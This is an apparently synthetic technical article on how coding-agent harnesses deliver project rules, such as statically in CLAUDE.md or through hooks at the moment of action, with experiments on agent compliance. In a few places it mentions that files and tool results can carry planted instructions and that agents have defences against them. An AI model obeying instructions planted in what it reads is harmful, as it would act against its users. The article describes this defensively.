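# Showing a coding agent its rules at the moment of action instead of in the system prompt

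## How a coding agent receives its rules

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read and change a programming project's files and run commands there. Developers who use one usually have rules for it, such as which command runs the tests, which folders hold generated code, and which files nobody should touch. They commonly write the rules in one file and give the agent the whole file when a session starts. Some tools can also wait to insert a rule until the agent opens a file or runs a command that the rule governs. The argument for waiting is that, in a long session, whatever the agent read at the start gets buried under later text. Whether agents follow rules more often this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how text reaches the model.

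### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) uses the word *harness* for the program that turns the model into an agent. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in it and sends back the results. The model specifies an action by writing a *tool call*, a structured request to do something such as read a file, edit a file or run a command. The model's *context* is all the text it receives when it produces its next reply.

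Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the context to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the context, and sends the whole context to the model again. One such round is a *step*.

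*How the agent loop works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives a four-step example. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. In step 1, the model requests a test run, which returns three failures. In step 2, it reads the source file and the test file. In step 3, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. In step 4, it reports the fix in plain text, and the cycle ends.

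Real work can run much longer. Anthropic says a refactoring job can take dozens of tool calls, and Bolin says a single user message can lead to hundreds. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports shorter runs. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, on tasks ranging from one small web endpoint to a whole dashboard page, the median session took 14 turns of the loop and the longest took 81.

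Because the harness resends everything at each step, a rule that entered the context at step 1 is still there, word for word, at step 80 unless something has removed it. The context grows at its end, so more and more text follows the rule. Bolin points out that OpenAI designed the old context to be an exact prefix of the new one, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only for a beginning that has not changed. When the user changes a permission setting mid-session, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier message as it was. A harness that adds a rule late in a session has the same reason to put it at the end.

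### From step 1 to step 80

The example rule from here on is *never edit a database migration that has been applied; add a new one*. A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, such as by adding a column. A migration tool runs each script once on each database and records that it has done so. If a developer later edits a script, the databases it has already run on stay as they were, but new databases get the edited version, so the two no longer match. The rule applies to the files under db/migrations. Anthropic's guide *Steering Claude Code* uses a similar rule, "migrations are append-only", as its example of a constraint that belongs to particular files.

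Suppose a user asks the agent to let customers store longer phone numbers and to fix whatever breaks. The agent works through the web form, the validation code and many tests. At step 79 it opens db/migrations/0042_add_phone.sql, which limits the column to 12 characters. At step 80 it has to write an edit, and the shortest way to finish is to change 12 to 20 in that file, which breaks the rule.

The context opens with the *system prompt*, where the agent's maker describes its role, tools and limits. The *instruction file*, usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, follows soon after and contains the project developers' own rules. These files are common. McMillan cites a figure of more than 40,000 open-source projects for AGENTS.md alone. Claude Code can read an AGENTS.md in place of a CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

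The system prompt and the instruction file are separate messages. According to Anthropic's support site, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message immediately after the system prompt. Codex likewise puts the user's standing instructions in a message with the role "user", which carries less weight than the roles "system" and "developer". An experiment that moves a rule from the system prompt to a later user message therefore changes the rule's weight as well as its position.

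Most of the context after the system prompt is tool output. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, a technical report on the open-source agent OpenDev, Bui (2026) reports that tool output takes up 70–80% of the available context and that a single file read takes 2,000 to 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If each of the 79 steps before the edit added one result of 2,000 tokens, about 158,000 tokens would separate the migration rule from the edit it governs. Many results are shorter, so this figure only illustrates the scale. Bui also reports that agents stop following rules from the system prompt after about 15 to 20 tool calls, but this is a builder's observation, unsupported by controlled measurements.

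A context also has a maximum size. When a session nears it, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the conversation with a summary or another shorter substitute, and the session continues from there. Codex does this once the token count passes a set threshold. OpenDev first tries measures that take less compute. At 80% of the limit, it replaces old tool results with short references, and a model summarises the middle of the conversation only at 99%.

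The effect of compaction on a rule depends on where the rule came from. If the user typed the migration rule into the chat at step 1, it is part of the history, and Anthropic warns that a summary may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. If the rule is in the project's main CLAUDE.md, Claude Code rereads the file after compaction, which restores the rule in full. The rule may even be closer to the agent's current work than before, because a summary has replaced all those file contents.

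What happens after compaction is less clear for a *path-scoped rule*, which loads only when the agent touches a file matching a path pattern. The table in *Steering Claude Code* lists rules as coming back after compaction, but the text below it describes path-scoped rules as gone until the agent touches a matching file again. If the text is correct, an agent that opened the migration at step 30 and had its context compacted at step 60 could write its edit at step 80 without the rule in context, unless something in between had made the harness reload it.

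### Three ways to deliver the rule

Under *static delivery*, the agent gets all its rules once, at the start. The migration rule is one line of CLAUDE.md, among the build commands and naming conventions, and it stays in the same early place in the context at every step. One advantage is that the agent has the rule when it plans. If it lays out the work at step 5, it can already decide on a new migration and may never open the old one to edit it.

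The drawback is that the same line takes up room in every session that never touches the database. Anthropic advises keeping CLAUDE.md under 200 lines, saying that irrelevant lines use up tokens and make the agent less likely to follow the ones that matter. It also tells users to move an entry out of the file if it matters for only one part of the codebase. This is vendor advice, and Anthropic gives no measurements to support it.

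In *voluntary lookup*, the agent has to find and open the rule itself. The starting context holds only a pointer, such as a line telling the agent that the database rules are in docs/database.md. Claude Code's skills work this way when the model chooses which to use. The harness loads each skill's name and short description at the start, and the full instructions enter the context once the model invokes the skill. The agent in the example might open the database rules at step 6, at step 78, or never. If it never opens them and edits the old migration, nobody can tell from the finished code whether it missed the rule or read it and broke it. A study of voluntary lookup therefore has to report both how often agents opened the rule and how often they followed it.

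In *point-of-action delivery*, the harness inserts a rule into the context when a condition, called the *trigger*, is met. The starting context need not contain the rule. Here the trigger is a read of a matching file. At step 79 the agent asks to read 0042_add_phone.sql, the path matches db/migrations, and the harness inserts the rule along with the file's contents. The rule is then among the last things in the model's context when it writes its edit at step 80. A path-scoped rule works this way, and so does a second CLAUDE.md placed inside db/migrations, which Claude Code loads when the agent reads a file there.

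If the harness shows a rule when the agent edits a file instead of when it reads the file, the model has already written the edit by the time the rule appears, and the rule can at best prompt a correction. Even when the read triggers the rule, a rule that arrives at step 79 cannot shape a plan made at step 5. By then the agent may have built other changes on the assumption that it would alter migration 0042, and it would have to redo some of that work to follow the rule.

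A harness can also combine these methods. A *reminder* is a short message, inserted during a session, that restates a rule the agent already has. OpenDev uses reminders. For example, when the agent tries to finish with items still open on its task list, the harness adds a message listing those items just before the next request to the model. If an agent has the migration rule in CLAUDE.md and gets it again at step 79, any gain over static delivery could come from the timing or from the repetition.

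### Showing a rule and blocking a call

Besides controlling what the model reads, a harness can refuse a tool call that breaks a rule, which is called *blocking*. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request and not a decision, so the harness can refuse the request instead of executing it. In Claude Code, a developer can block tool calls with a *hook*, a program that the harness runs at a fixed event, such as the moment before a tool call. If a hook refuses the edit to migration 0042, the file stays unchanged regardless of what the model has read.

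Anthropic recommends blocking any action that absolutely must not happen. It says Claude usually follows a written prohibition but can fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains planted instructions. Joshi similarly believes, without claiming to have tested it, that a sentence in the prompt changes how likely a habit is but doesn't determine whether it occurs.

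Blocking an action usually shows the agent the rule as well. When the harness denies a call, it returns a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and the model typically tries something else. The agent might propose an edit to 0042, read in the rejection that it must add a new migration, and then write 0057_lengthen_phone.sql. This session passes if a study scores the final files, but fails if it scores first attempts, because the agent's first attempt broke the rule. Both measures are valid, but only first attempts can reveal whether the text of a rule, shown at the right moment, changed what the model chose to do. Many products and experiments show rules and block violations together, so interpreting their results requires knowing which measure they used.

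Blocking an action also cannot always replace showing the rule, because blocking needs a test that a program can run. The example rule forbids edits to *applied* migrations, but a hook that checks only the path cannot distinguish an applied migration from one that the agent wrote ten steps ago and may still correct. The developer would have to make the hook query the database or accept that it will sometimes block legitimate edits. If the harness only shows the rule, it can do so for every file in the folder and leave the model to judge whether the rule applies, though the model may judge wrongly.

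### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The question is whether an agent follows a rule more often when the harness shows it at the moment of action than when the harness gives it, in the same words, at the start. The cleanest test would run the phone-number task many times with one model and one harness. In half the sessions, CLAUDE.md would contain the migration rule. In the other half, the harness would insert the identical sentence when the agent first opened a file under db/migrations. Nothing would block the edit. The test would measure a *compliance rate* for each half, which is the share of cases where the rule applied in which the agent followed it.

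The fair denominator for the success rate is the number of sessions whose task called for a change to an existing table. An agent that has had the rule since step 1 may go straight to a new migration without ever opening an old one. Counting only sessions in which the agent opened an applied migration would leave out these successes and make static delivery look worse than it is.

Few real comparisons isolate the effect of timing. A system that delivers rules at the point of action will often show the agent one rule where the instruction file held forty, so the agent has less to read and also sees it more recently. A person or program has selected the relevant rule, and that selection may account for much of any improvement. If the original file stays in place, the agent sees the rule twice. If a hook rejects bad edits, compliance in the final files rises even if the model ignores the rule.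 These differences may all be good reasons to adopt such a system, even though they aren't effects of timing.

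## How a rule is triggered by an action and where its text appears

The model's context is fixed while it writes a reply, so anything the harness adds takes effect only with the next request. Point-of-action delivery therefore means choosing which rules to add and between which replies to add them. If the harness adds a rule one reply too late, the model will already have written the edit that the rule governs.

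### The events

In Claude Code, developers attach hooks to named events. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* listed 33 events in November 2026, but only a few matter for delivering rules.

A hook can add text before the user's first prompt when a session starts. This is static delivery, but a program writes the text, so it can include facts that nobody keeps current in an instruction file, such as which migrations have already run on the production database.

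When the user submits a prompt, a hook can add text alongside it. The hook can search the prompt for words that suggest a rule, but users tend to describe a goal without naming the files involved. The request for longer phone numbers mentions neither migrations nor the database, so a search for those words finds nothing. Even if the search succeeded, the rule would enter the context at step 1 and fall further back with each later step, as any line of CLAUDE.md does.

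A file read is often the first sign that the agent is about to work on that file. In Claude Code, a read is a tool call, so hooks can catch it through the events before and after tool calls, though it has no separate event of its own. A read also triggers path-scoped rules, which don't need a hook.

Claude Code fires an event called PreToolUse after the model writes a tool call and before the harness runs it. A hook on this event can refuse the call, pass it to the user for approval, rewrite its input, or add text to the context.

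After a tool call, PostToolUse fires if the call succeeded and PostToolUseFailure fires if it failed. A model can request several calls in one reply, and PostToolBatch fires once when all of them have finished, just before the next request to the model. Anthropic recommends PostToolBatch for text that depends on the whole set of calls. For example, a hook must look at both edits to check a rule that a schema and its documentation change together.

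The Stop event fires when the agent tries to finish. A hook can then add guidance and keep the conversation going. For example, it could compare the project's files with the last commit and tell the agent that it has changed an applied migration. After hooks have continued the turn eight times in a row without a tool call, Claude Code ends it anyway.

Hooks can run before and after compaction. Whatever a PreCompact hook prints is added to the instructions for the summary, so a developer can ask for the migration rule to be kept word for word. A PostCompact hook receives the finished summary but cannot add text to the context. To add text after compaction, the developer has to use the session-start event, which fires again with the source marked as "compact".

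### The conditions

The harness looks for a rule when an event occurs, and a condition determines which rule, if any, it shows the agent. The table lists six kinds of condition, each applied to the migration rule.

| Condition | Test for the migration rule | Deterministic? | Example of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path pattern | The file is under db/migrations | Yes | A shell command changes the file, so the call has no file path to match |
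| Tool name | The call is an edit or a write | Yes | The agent edits through the shell |
| Command pattern | The shell command starts with the migration tool's name | Yes, but parsing a command is approximate | A script runs the tool under another name |
| Code symbol | The file or edit contains ALTER TABLE or a named function | Yes | A library generates the statement |
| Semantic similarity | A numerical representation of the current work is close enough to that of the rule | Yes, if the model and threshold stay fixed | The two texts describe the same thing in different words |
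| Classifier's verdict | A second model judges whether the call alters an applied migration | Usually not | The second model misjudges the call |

A deterministic condition always gives the same result for the same input, which makes it easy to test. It can still miss relevant actions, because a path or tool name is only a proxy for what the developer cares about. For example, if the agent changes 12 to 20 in migration 0042 with the text-replacement command sed, it is using the shell tool, called Bash in Claude Code, so a hook set to run on Edit or Write doesn't run. Anthropic documents this gap and points to another event, FileChanged, which fires when a file changes on disk, whatever made the change. However, a FileChanged hook cannot pass text to the model during the session, so it can detect the shell edit but can't show the agent the rule.

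Anthropic partly fixed this in the autumn of 2026. When a shell command changes files in a Git repository, Claude Code can pass a list of those files to the hook that runs after the command. Anthropic calls the list best effort and says it is for finding what to review, not for enforcing a policy.

The same documentation describes several smaller problems that can keep a rule from appearing. If the user mentions a file with the @ sign, Claude Code copies its contents into the prompt without a tool call, so no hook for reads fires. On Windows, paths arrive with backslashes, so a check for `/migrations/` never matches. The pattern `Edit(src/**)` covers only the src folder in the working directory, and covering every folder of that name requires `Edit(**/src/**)`. None of these problems produces an error, so the finished session looks the same as one in which the agent saw the rule and ignored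 it.

When Claude Code cannot work out which commands a shell line will run, it runs the hook regardless of the hook's pattern. An unnecessary run uses only a few extra tokens if the hook just adds text, but it may block legitimate work if the hook refuses calls without checking further.

Similarity matching and classifiers can catch cases that nobody foresaw when writing the patterns. A path pattern can miss a migration saved in a scripts folder, while a second model reading the call might recognise it. Claude Code supports this with *prompt hooks*, which send a question to a Claude model and use its answer as the decision. It also has experimental *agent hooks*, in which a second agent can read and search files before deciding. Both add a model call to the event that triggers them and make a session harder to reproduce, because the second model may give different verdicts on the same call.

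### Path-scoped rules and hooks in current products

Claude Code offers two ways to deliver a rule at the point of action. The simpler is the path-scoped rule, a text file in the folder .claude/rules with a path pattern in its header:

```
---
paths:
  - "db/migrations/**"
---
Applied migrations are append-only. Put schema changes in a new migration.
```

Each time Claude Code loads such a file, it fires an event called InstructionsLoaded, which Anthropic provides for logging. The log entry includes the reason for the load and, for a path match, the file whose access triggered it. When a file is reloaded after compaction, the reason is "compact". Anthropic's guides are unclear about whether path-scoped rules return after compaction, but a developer can check this for a given version by compacting a session and reading the log. Experimenters also need the log to confirm that a rule was in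 the context before the edit.

The other way is a hook that returns text in a field called additionalContext:

```
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PostToolUse",
    "additionalContext": "Migration 0042 has been applied. Schema changes go in a new migration."
  }
}
```

A hook takes more work than a path-scoped rule, but it can compute its text. The hook above could query the database and output nothing when migration 0042 is still unapplied. This avoids the false alarms a path pattern alone would produce. Anthropic gives similar uses for the field, such as telling the agent which test command applies to the file it just edited, and recommends CLAUDE.md for instructions that never change.

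If the field's value is longer than 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves the text to a file and gives the model the path and a preview of at most 2,000 characters. It does not ask the model to open the file. A developer who pastes a long style guide into a hook may therefore unintentionally leave it up to the model whether to read the whole guide.

These features are recent and still changing. In July 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Code did not see what a hook printed if the hook exited normally. A hook that exited with code 2 could send an error message to the model, and on PreToolUse this also blocked the call. By December 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* listed eight hook events and described adding text at session start and with each prompt. The documentation of May 2026 also covers additionalContext around tool calls and loading rules by path.

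Changes can also break an existing setup. In May 2026, a hook could deny a request by exiting with code 2 when Claude Code was about to ask for permission. By November, the same exit code had no effect on that event. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked his descriptions against version 2.1.322 on 12 November and found that Anthropic had added 41 documentation pages and removed 29 since his August edition. Results from an experiment on hooks therefore apply to the version the researchers ran.

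Cursor and GitHub Copilot have both had close equivalents of the path-scoped rule since mid-2025 or earlier. Cursor keeps rules in `.cursor/rules`, and a rule's header can contain path patterns. A Cursor rule can instead have a description that the model uses to decide whether to open it, which is voluntary lookup. Copilot reads files ending in `.instructions.md`, with the path pattern in the `applyTo` field.

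Codex matches this approach less closely because it delivers rules statically, based on the folder in which the session starts. It gathers AGENTS.md files along the path from the project's root to that folder, so an AGENTS.md inside db/migrations takes effect only if the user starts Codex there.

All three products have also added hooks, Cursor in late 2025 and the other two by spring 2026. Their events and fields differ from Claude Code's, so a rule that reaches the model in one product may not reach it in another. A log entry showing that a hook ran does not prove that the model received its text. One simple test is to have the hook add an arbitrary phrase and then ask the model to repeat it.

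### When a hook fires before a write

The name PreToolUse suggests that a hook can remind the agent of a rule just before it acts. Whether it can depends on when the model reads the text, and Anthropic's documentation settles this for Claude Code. PreToolUse fires after the model has written the call's parameters. Claude Code then places the additionalContext next to the tool result, and the model reads it on the next request. If the hook lets the call go ahead, the order at step 80 is as follows:

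1. The model writes an edit that changes 12 to 20 in migration 0042.
2. The hook fires and returns the migration rule as additionalContext.
3. The harness makes the edit.
4. The harness sends the model the result of the edit, with the rule beside it.

Although the hook fires before the call, the model receives the added text only with the result. The rule arrives too late to affect the edit that triggered it, but it can still affect the next edit or prompt the agent to undo this one.

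In any harness, text added after the model has finished a reply cannot change that reply. The harness can control whether a tool call in that reply is carried out before the model runs again. Claude Code carries out the call unless a hook prevents it, and its May 2026 documentation describes the same placement of the text as the November version.

A hook can also attach a reason to its decision, and a developer can put the rule there instead, but who sees the reason depends on the decision. When the hook denies a call, Claude Code shows the reason to the model. When it passes the call to the user for approval, the reason normally appears in the user's permission prompt. When it allows the call, Claude Code writes the reason to a debug log, so neither the model nor the user sees the rule in the conversation.

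In an experiment, "the rule appeared before the write" can describe two different treatments. In one, the model had the rule when it composed the edit. In the other, a program fired before the file changed, but the model read the rule afterwards. Only the first treatment can improve the agent's first attempt at that edit, so the mechanism guarantees that a study using the second will find no effect on first attempts.

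### Three remedies, traced through the example

If the rule is triggered when the agent reads migration 0042 at step 79, its text arrives with the file's contents, so at step 80 the agent can put the change in 0057_lengthen_phone.sql on the first attempt. The hook can use either tool event, because Claude Code puts the text next to the result in both cases. A path-scoped rule has the same effect, with no program to maintain.

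This remedy assumes that the agent reads the file shortly before editing it. If the agent opens the migration at step 30 and returns to edit it at step 80, 50 steps of other text separate the rule from the edit. The agent may also have seen the contents through a shell search, which a hook for file reads would not catch. Some actions that rules govern don't require a read at all. For example, a rule about how to name new migrations applies when the agent creates a file, which it can do without opening any existing migrations.

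Parallel calls are another exception. If the model requests a read of one migration and an edit of another in the same reply, it has written the edit before the read can trigger any rule.

Agents also read files more often than they edit them. If reading a migration triggers a rule, an agent that opens twenty migrations to understand the schema triggers it twenty times, even if it edits none of them. The harness has to recognise repeats, or the reminders will clutter the context.

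**A hook can refuse the call and give the rule as the reason.** The hook denies the edit at step 80, and at step 81 the model reads the rule in the refusal and writes 0057. This places the rule right next to the decision it governs, and only when the agent is about to break it.

Refusing an edit wastes that edit and adds one more request. If the hook cannot reliably tell whether the rule applies, a developer could make it refuse only the first attempt and allow a repeated call. The agent then has to consider the rule, but it can go ahead if the rule doesn't apply. A study would have to report this variant separately from a block, because it only makes the agent reconsider.

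A refusal also depends on the hook working. On most events, if a hook crashes or times out, Claude Code carries out the action anyway. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix, does not stop the action either. A developer can reverse this with the onFailure setting, which needs version 2.1.295 or later. For a firm prohibition, Anthropic advises using the permission system, because a hook's command filter is only best effort. Soldani similarly distinguishes instructions, which he calls advisory, from permission rules, which the software enforces. By this distinction, text that a hook adds to the context is still advisory, even when it is well timed.

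**Correct after the write.** The edit to migration 0042 goes through at step 80. A hook that runs after the call returns the rule, and the model reads it at step 81 beside the message that the edit succeeded. The agent now has to restore the old file and write the new migration, but it may do only one. For example, it might add migration 0057 but leave 12 changed to 20 in migration 0042, so new databases get the change twice.

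A hook that runs after the tool call can inspect the actual result. It can run a formatter or the tests and report what went wrong, which a check on the proposed text cannot fully replace. This works well for mistakes the agent can easily undo, but not for a command that deletes data or applies a bad migration to a live database, because the agent sees the rule only after the damage is done.

| | Earlier read | Refusal | Correction |
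|---|---|---|---|
| Model first reads the rule | Before writing the edit | After writing it, before it runs | After it has run |
| Migration 0042 at that moment | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |
| Extra work if the agent then complies | None | One new attempt | Restore the file and write the new one |
| Main weakness | There may be no read, or an old one | Needs a reliable test | Cannot undo every action |

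The methods combine well. A developer might show the rule on the first read and refuse edits that still break it.

### A delivery algorithm

A harness with many rules needs a way to choose which ones to show. In *cue-anchored delivery*, each rule has a cue, something concrete that appears in the agent's work when the rule applies, such as a path, a function name or a command. The developer picks the cue when writing the rule, while the reason for it is still fresh. A system based on semantic similarity instead searches for relevant rules during the session.

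A good cue appears before the model has composed the action. For the migration rule, opening a file in db/migrations is a better cue than the words ALTER TABLE in a proposed edit, because by then the model has written the edit. The following procedure works with either and runs on every event that can trigger a rule:

```
shown = {}     # one record per agent: rule id -> text already in its context

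on event(e):
    hits = rules whose cue matches e                      # match
    hits = hits where shown[id] differs from the text     # drop repeats
    sort hits by priority, highest first
    left = BUDGET

    for rule in hits:
        cost = tokens(rule.text) + LABEL_ALLOWANCE
        if cost > left:                                   # token budget
            log(e, rule.id, "over budget")
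            continue

        message = rule.text
        if rule.evidence changed after rule.last_checked:
            message += " (may be out of date)"            # flag stale rules
        message = rule.source + ": " + message            # label the source

        insert message next to the result of e            # insert
        left = left - cost
        shown[rule.id] = rule.text
        log(e, rule.id, "shown")                          # log

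on compaction:
    remove from shown every rule whose full text
    is missing from the new context                       # re-arm
```

At step 79, the agent reads migration 0042, and the file's path matches the rule's cue. The record has no entry for the rule, so showing it would not be a repeat, and its 60 tokens fit the budget. The harness adds the name of the rule's source file, inserts the message beside the migration's contents and records the insertion. If the agent opens 0041 at step 82, the path matches again, but the rule is already in the context, so the harness adds nothing.

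Claude Code avoids some repetition for *subagents*, which are secondary agents that the main agent starts for part of a job. A hook can add text when a subagent starts. Anthropic says that if the hook runs again for the same subagent, Claude Code skips the text while the earlier copy is still in the context, and inserts it again once automatic compaction has removed that copy. Anthropic describes no such check for text added around tool calls, so a developer should have the hook keep its own record of what it has added. Each agent needs a separate record because hooks also run inside subagents, and a rule shown to the main agent may be missing from a subagent's context.

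The developer also has to manage the total amount of text that hooks add. When several hooks return text for one event, the model receives all of it, and the limit of 10,000 characters applies to each piece separately. Ten hooks could therefore add 100,000 characters alongside a single file read. Delivering that much text at the moment of action would recreate the problem of a crowded instruction file in the middle of the conversation.

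The staleness check compares a rule with the thing it describes. A rule that names a test command may be out of date once someone changes the build configuration. Stored text can go stale too. When a user resumes a session, Claude Code replays the text that its mid-session hooks added and does not rerun those hooks for past turns. Suppose a hook added a note yesterday that migrations had been applied up to 0042, and a colleague has since applied 0043. The resumed agent still reads yesterday's note. If the harness then adds a corrected note, the context contains both, so the new note should be marked as replacing the old one.

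Re-arming a rule by removing it from the record lets the harness show it again, but only at the next matching event. An agent that edits the migration after compaction without rereading it still lacks the rule. The harness can cover this case by restoring the rules for recently opened files as soon as compaction ends. Alternatively, a refusal at step 80 can serve as a backstop.

Without the log, a developer who finds an edited migration cannot tell whether the cue failed to match, the budget ran out, or the agent read the rule and broke it. Each problem needs a different fix.

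### The role of the message

A message's role affects how much weight the model gives it. Tool results commonly rank below even user messages because they contain text from files and web pages that strangers may have written, and a safe agent shouldn't obey every instruction it finds there.

Moving the migration rule can therefore change its status. In CLAUDE.md, it is part of a user message. When a hook around a tool call supplies it, it appears next to a tool result, inside a wrapper that Anthropic calls a *system reminder*. Experiments are needed to find out how much weight a model gives to text in that position, since this can't be inferred from the wrapper's name or location. A message formatted as a reminder, whatever its role, may also have come from somewhere other than the harness.

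The wording can matter for the same reason. Anthropic advises developers to write added text as facts about the project, not as commands from the system. Such commands can trigger Claude's defences against planted instructions, and Claude may then report the text to the user instead of acting on it. By this advice, "Schema changes in this project go in new migrations" is safer than "SYSTEM: you must never edit this file". A developer who follows the advice when moving a rule from CLAUDE.md into a hook changes its timing, role and wording together, so a fair test of timing would have to use the factual version in both places.

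### What the tokens cost

Static delivery sends every rule with every request. Suppose a project has fifty rules of 60 tokens each and a session takes 100 requests. The rules take up 3,000 tokens per request, and the total is:

50 × 60 × 100 = 300,000 input tokens

Now suppose the session needs only three of the rules, and the harness inserts them at requests 20, 50 and 80. Each stays in the history from then on, so the first appears in 81 requests, the second in 51 and the third in 21:

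60 × (81 + 51 + 21) = 60 × 153 = 9,180 input tokens

Static delivery uses about 33 times as many tokens as showing rules at the moment of action. The saving comes almost entirely from leaving out 47 rules that never applied in the session. If the instruction file had contained only the three rules that did apply, static delivery would have used 18,000 tokens, and the change in timing would have saved less than 9,000.

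Even 300,000 tokens is a small part of a long session. If each request adds a 2,000-token tool result, the harness sends about 9.9 million tokens of tool results over the 100 requests, and the fifty rules add 3% to that.

*Prompt caching*, which reuses earlier computation for an unchanged beginning of the prompt, shrinks the difference further because the provider charges less for that part. Prices vary, but this example assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, that storing them carries no surcharge and that the cache doesn't expire. The fifty rules then cost the full price once and a tenth of it 99 times, equivalent to 32,700 tokens at full price. The three inserted rules cost the equivalent of 1,080. The ratio is still about 30 to 1, but the absolute gap falls from 290,820 tokens to 31,620.

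Adding a rule at the end of the context keeps the cache usable, whereas editing the system prompt makes the provider process everything after the edit again. In the session above, edits to the system prompt at requests 20, 50 and 80 would lose the cache for 36,000, 96,000 and 156,000 tokens of earlier tool results. At the illustrative price, this adds the equivalent of 259,200 full-price tokens, nearly eight times what it cost to keep all fifty rules in place from the start. Swapping rules in and out of the system prompt to save tokens can easily cost more than it saves. Anthropic's repeat check for subagents leaves the first copy of the text where it is so that the subagent's cache stays intact.

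The remedies for late hooks differ in cost because a refusal adds a whole request, while a rule attached to a file read is sent with a request that the harness was going to make anyway. At step 81, the added request contains about 160,000 tokens of earlier tool results, which at the cached price cost as much as roughly 16,000 uncached tokens. The model's second attempt adds output tokens to that. One refusal therefore costs far more than three well-timed rules, though probably less than repairing two databases that no longer match.

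## Experiments on rules given once, at the start

Agents often break rules they have had from the start, which leaves room for showing a rule at the moment of action to raise compliance. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from late 2025 on 217 coding tasks in three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Each task had a checklist of about 33 yes-or-no items, drawn from the system prompt, the project's files, the user's requests and other sources. Three language models judged each session against its checklist. Depending on the model, the agents passed 79.75% to 85.64% of the items that applied, but passed every item in only 9.66% to 28.11% of tasks.

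The best model passed all 30 items in 28% of tasks. If it had passed each item independently at its average rate, that figure would be about 1%, so its failures must cluster in some sessions. Some items concern reminders that the harness inserted mid-session, so the benchmark doesn't only measure compliance with rules given at the start. Compliance may be lower in real projects, where *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports a mean of 59.8% over 2,053 instructions.

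These averages don't explain why agents break rules. Other experimenters have varied a rule's wording, its place in the context and the file that contains it.

### File layout and session length

McMillan ran the 1,650 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier to test whether the layout of the instruction file matters. The target rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The stated reason was an internal audit system. The rule is deliberately trivial, so misunderstanding can't explain a violation, and a script can check every function. The comment appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from sessions without the rule, so the rule was the cause wherever it did appear.

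The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small TypeScript web project. It tested each version of the file in 50 sessions, 10 on each of five tasks.

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
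| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; plus AGENTS.md; plus two CLAUDE.md files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For length and contradiction, the data favour no effect over an effect by roughly ten or twenty to one. For position and number of files, McMillan could rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

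The result for length does not support Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines, at least for a rule this simple. The result for position has little bearing on timing, because moving a rule from the top to the bottom of a 250-line file barely changes its distance from an edit at step 80. The whole file holds two to three thousand tokens, about as much as a single file read, while that distance was about 158,000 tokens in the phone-number example.

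In the sessions with CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, the agent received some rules at the moment of action, but the target rule stayed in the main file throughout. Compliance with the target rule was six points lower than in sessions with a single file, though the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.053 before correction). If the drop is real, rules that arrive late may make the agent less likely to follow the rules it already had. A study that scored only the late rules would miss this effect.

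The task affected compliance far more than the layout did. Compliance ranged from 45.1% when the agent refactored a sidebar to 84.4% when it built a button. The odds of compliance (the ratio of compliant to non-compliant cases) also fell during a session, by an average of 5.6% with each function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would be at about 69% after ten more functions and 56% after twenty.

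The actual decline was less regular. Compliance fell steeply when the agent built an analytics dashboard, fell less when it built the sidebar, and did not fall overall when it added a login system. In the dashboard's component files, compliance was 98% for the first three functions of the session, 66% for functions 4 to 15, and 14% for functions 16 to 23. In page and layout files, it stayed high throughout.

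The decline may happen because later text buries the rule, and McMillan recommends hooks that show the rule again during the session. However, no session in the study used such a hook, and McMillan hadn't planned to test for the decline but noticed it while analysing the data. Some other results also fit this explanation poorly. Among the 756 sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, fairly early in the session. Agents still marked 55% of their functions after that, so they hadn't simply lost the rule. The number of functions also predicted compliance better than the number of turns, although every turn adds text to the context.

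The kind of function an agent writes also changes during a session, and agents may be less inclined to add the comment to some kinds. The agent may also imitate its own earlier functions, so that one omission leads to more. The study cannot separate these causes. In 112 of 1,150 sessions the agent mentioned the rule, yet 28% of the functions in those sessions still lacked the comment. Restating a rule evidently doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, which is a reason for caution about reminders.

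A direct test would repeat the sessions with a hook that inserts the same sentence after every few functions. Compliance should hold steady if burial causes the decline, and keep falling if the changing mix of functions does. Even if compliance held steady, the test would not show whether the timing of the sentence or its repetition was responsible. McMillan lists PreToolUse among the suitable hooks, but text inserted by that hook could help only with later functions.

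Compliance rates also varied by model and codebase. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 54.9% of functions and Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%. Sonnet's rate fell to 56.7% on a larger codebase. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code with a different reasoning setting, and in 18 of 100 sessions it asked a question instead of writing code.

### Four ways to word one rule

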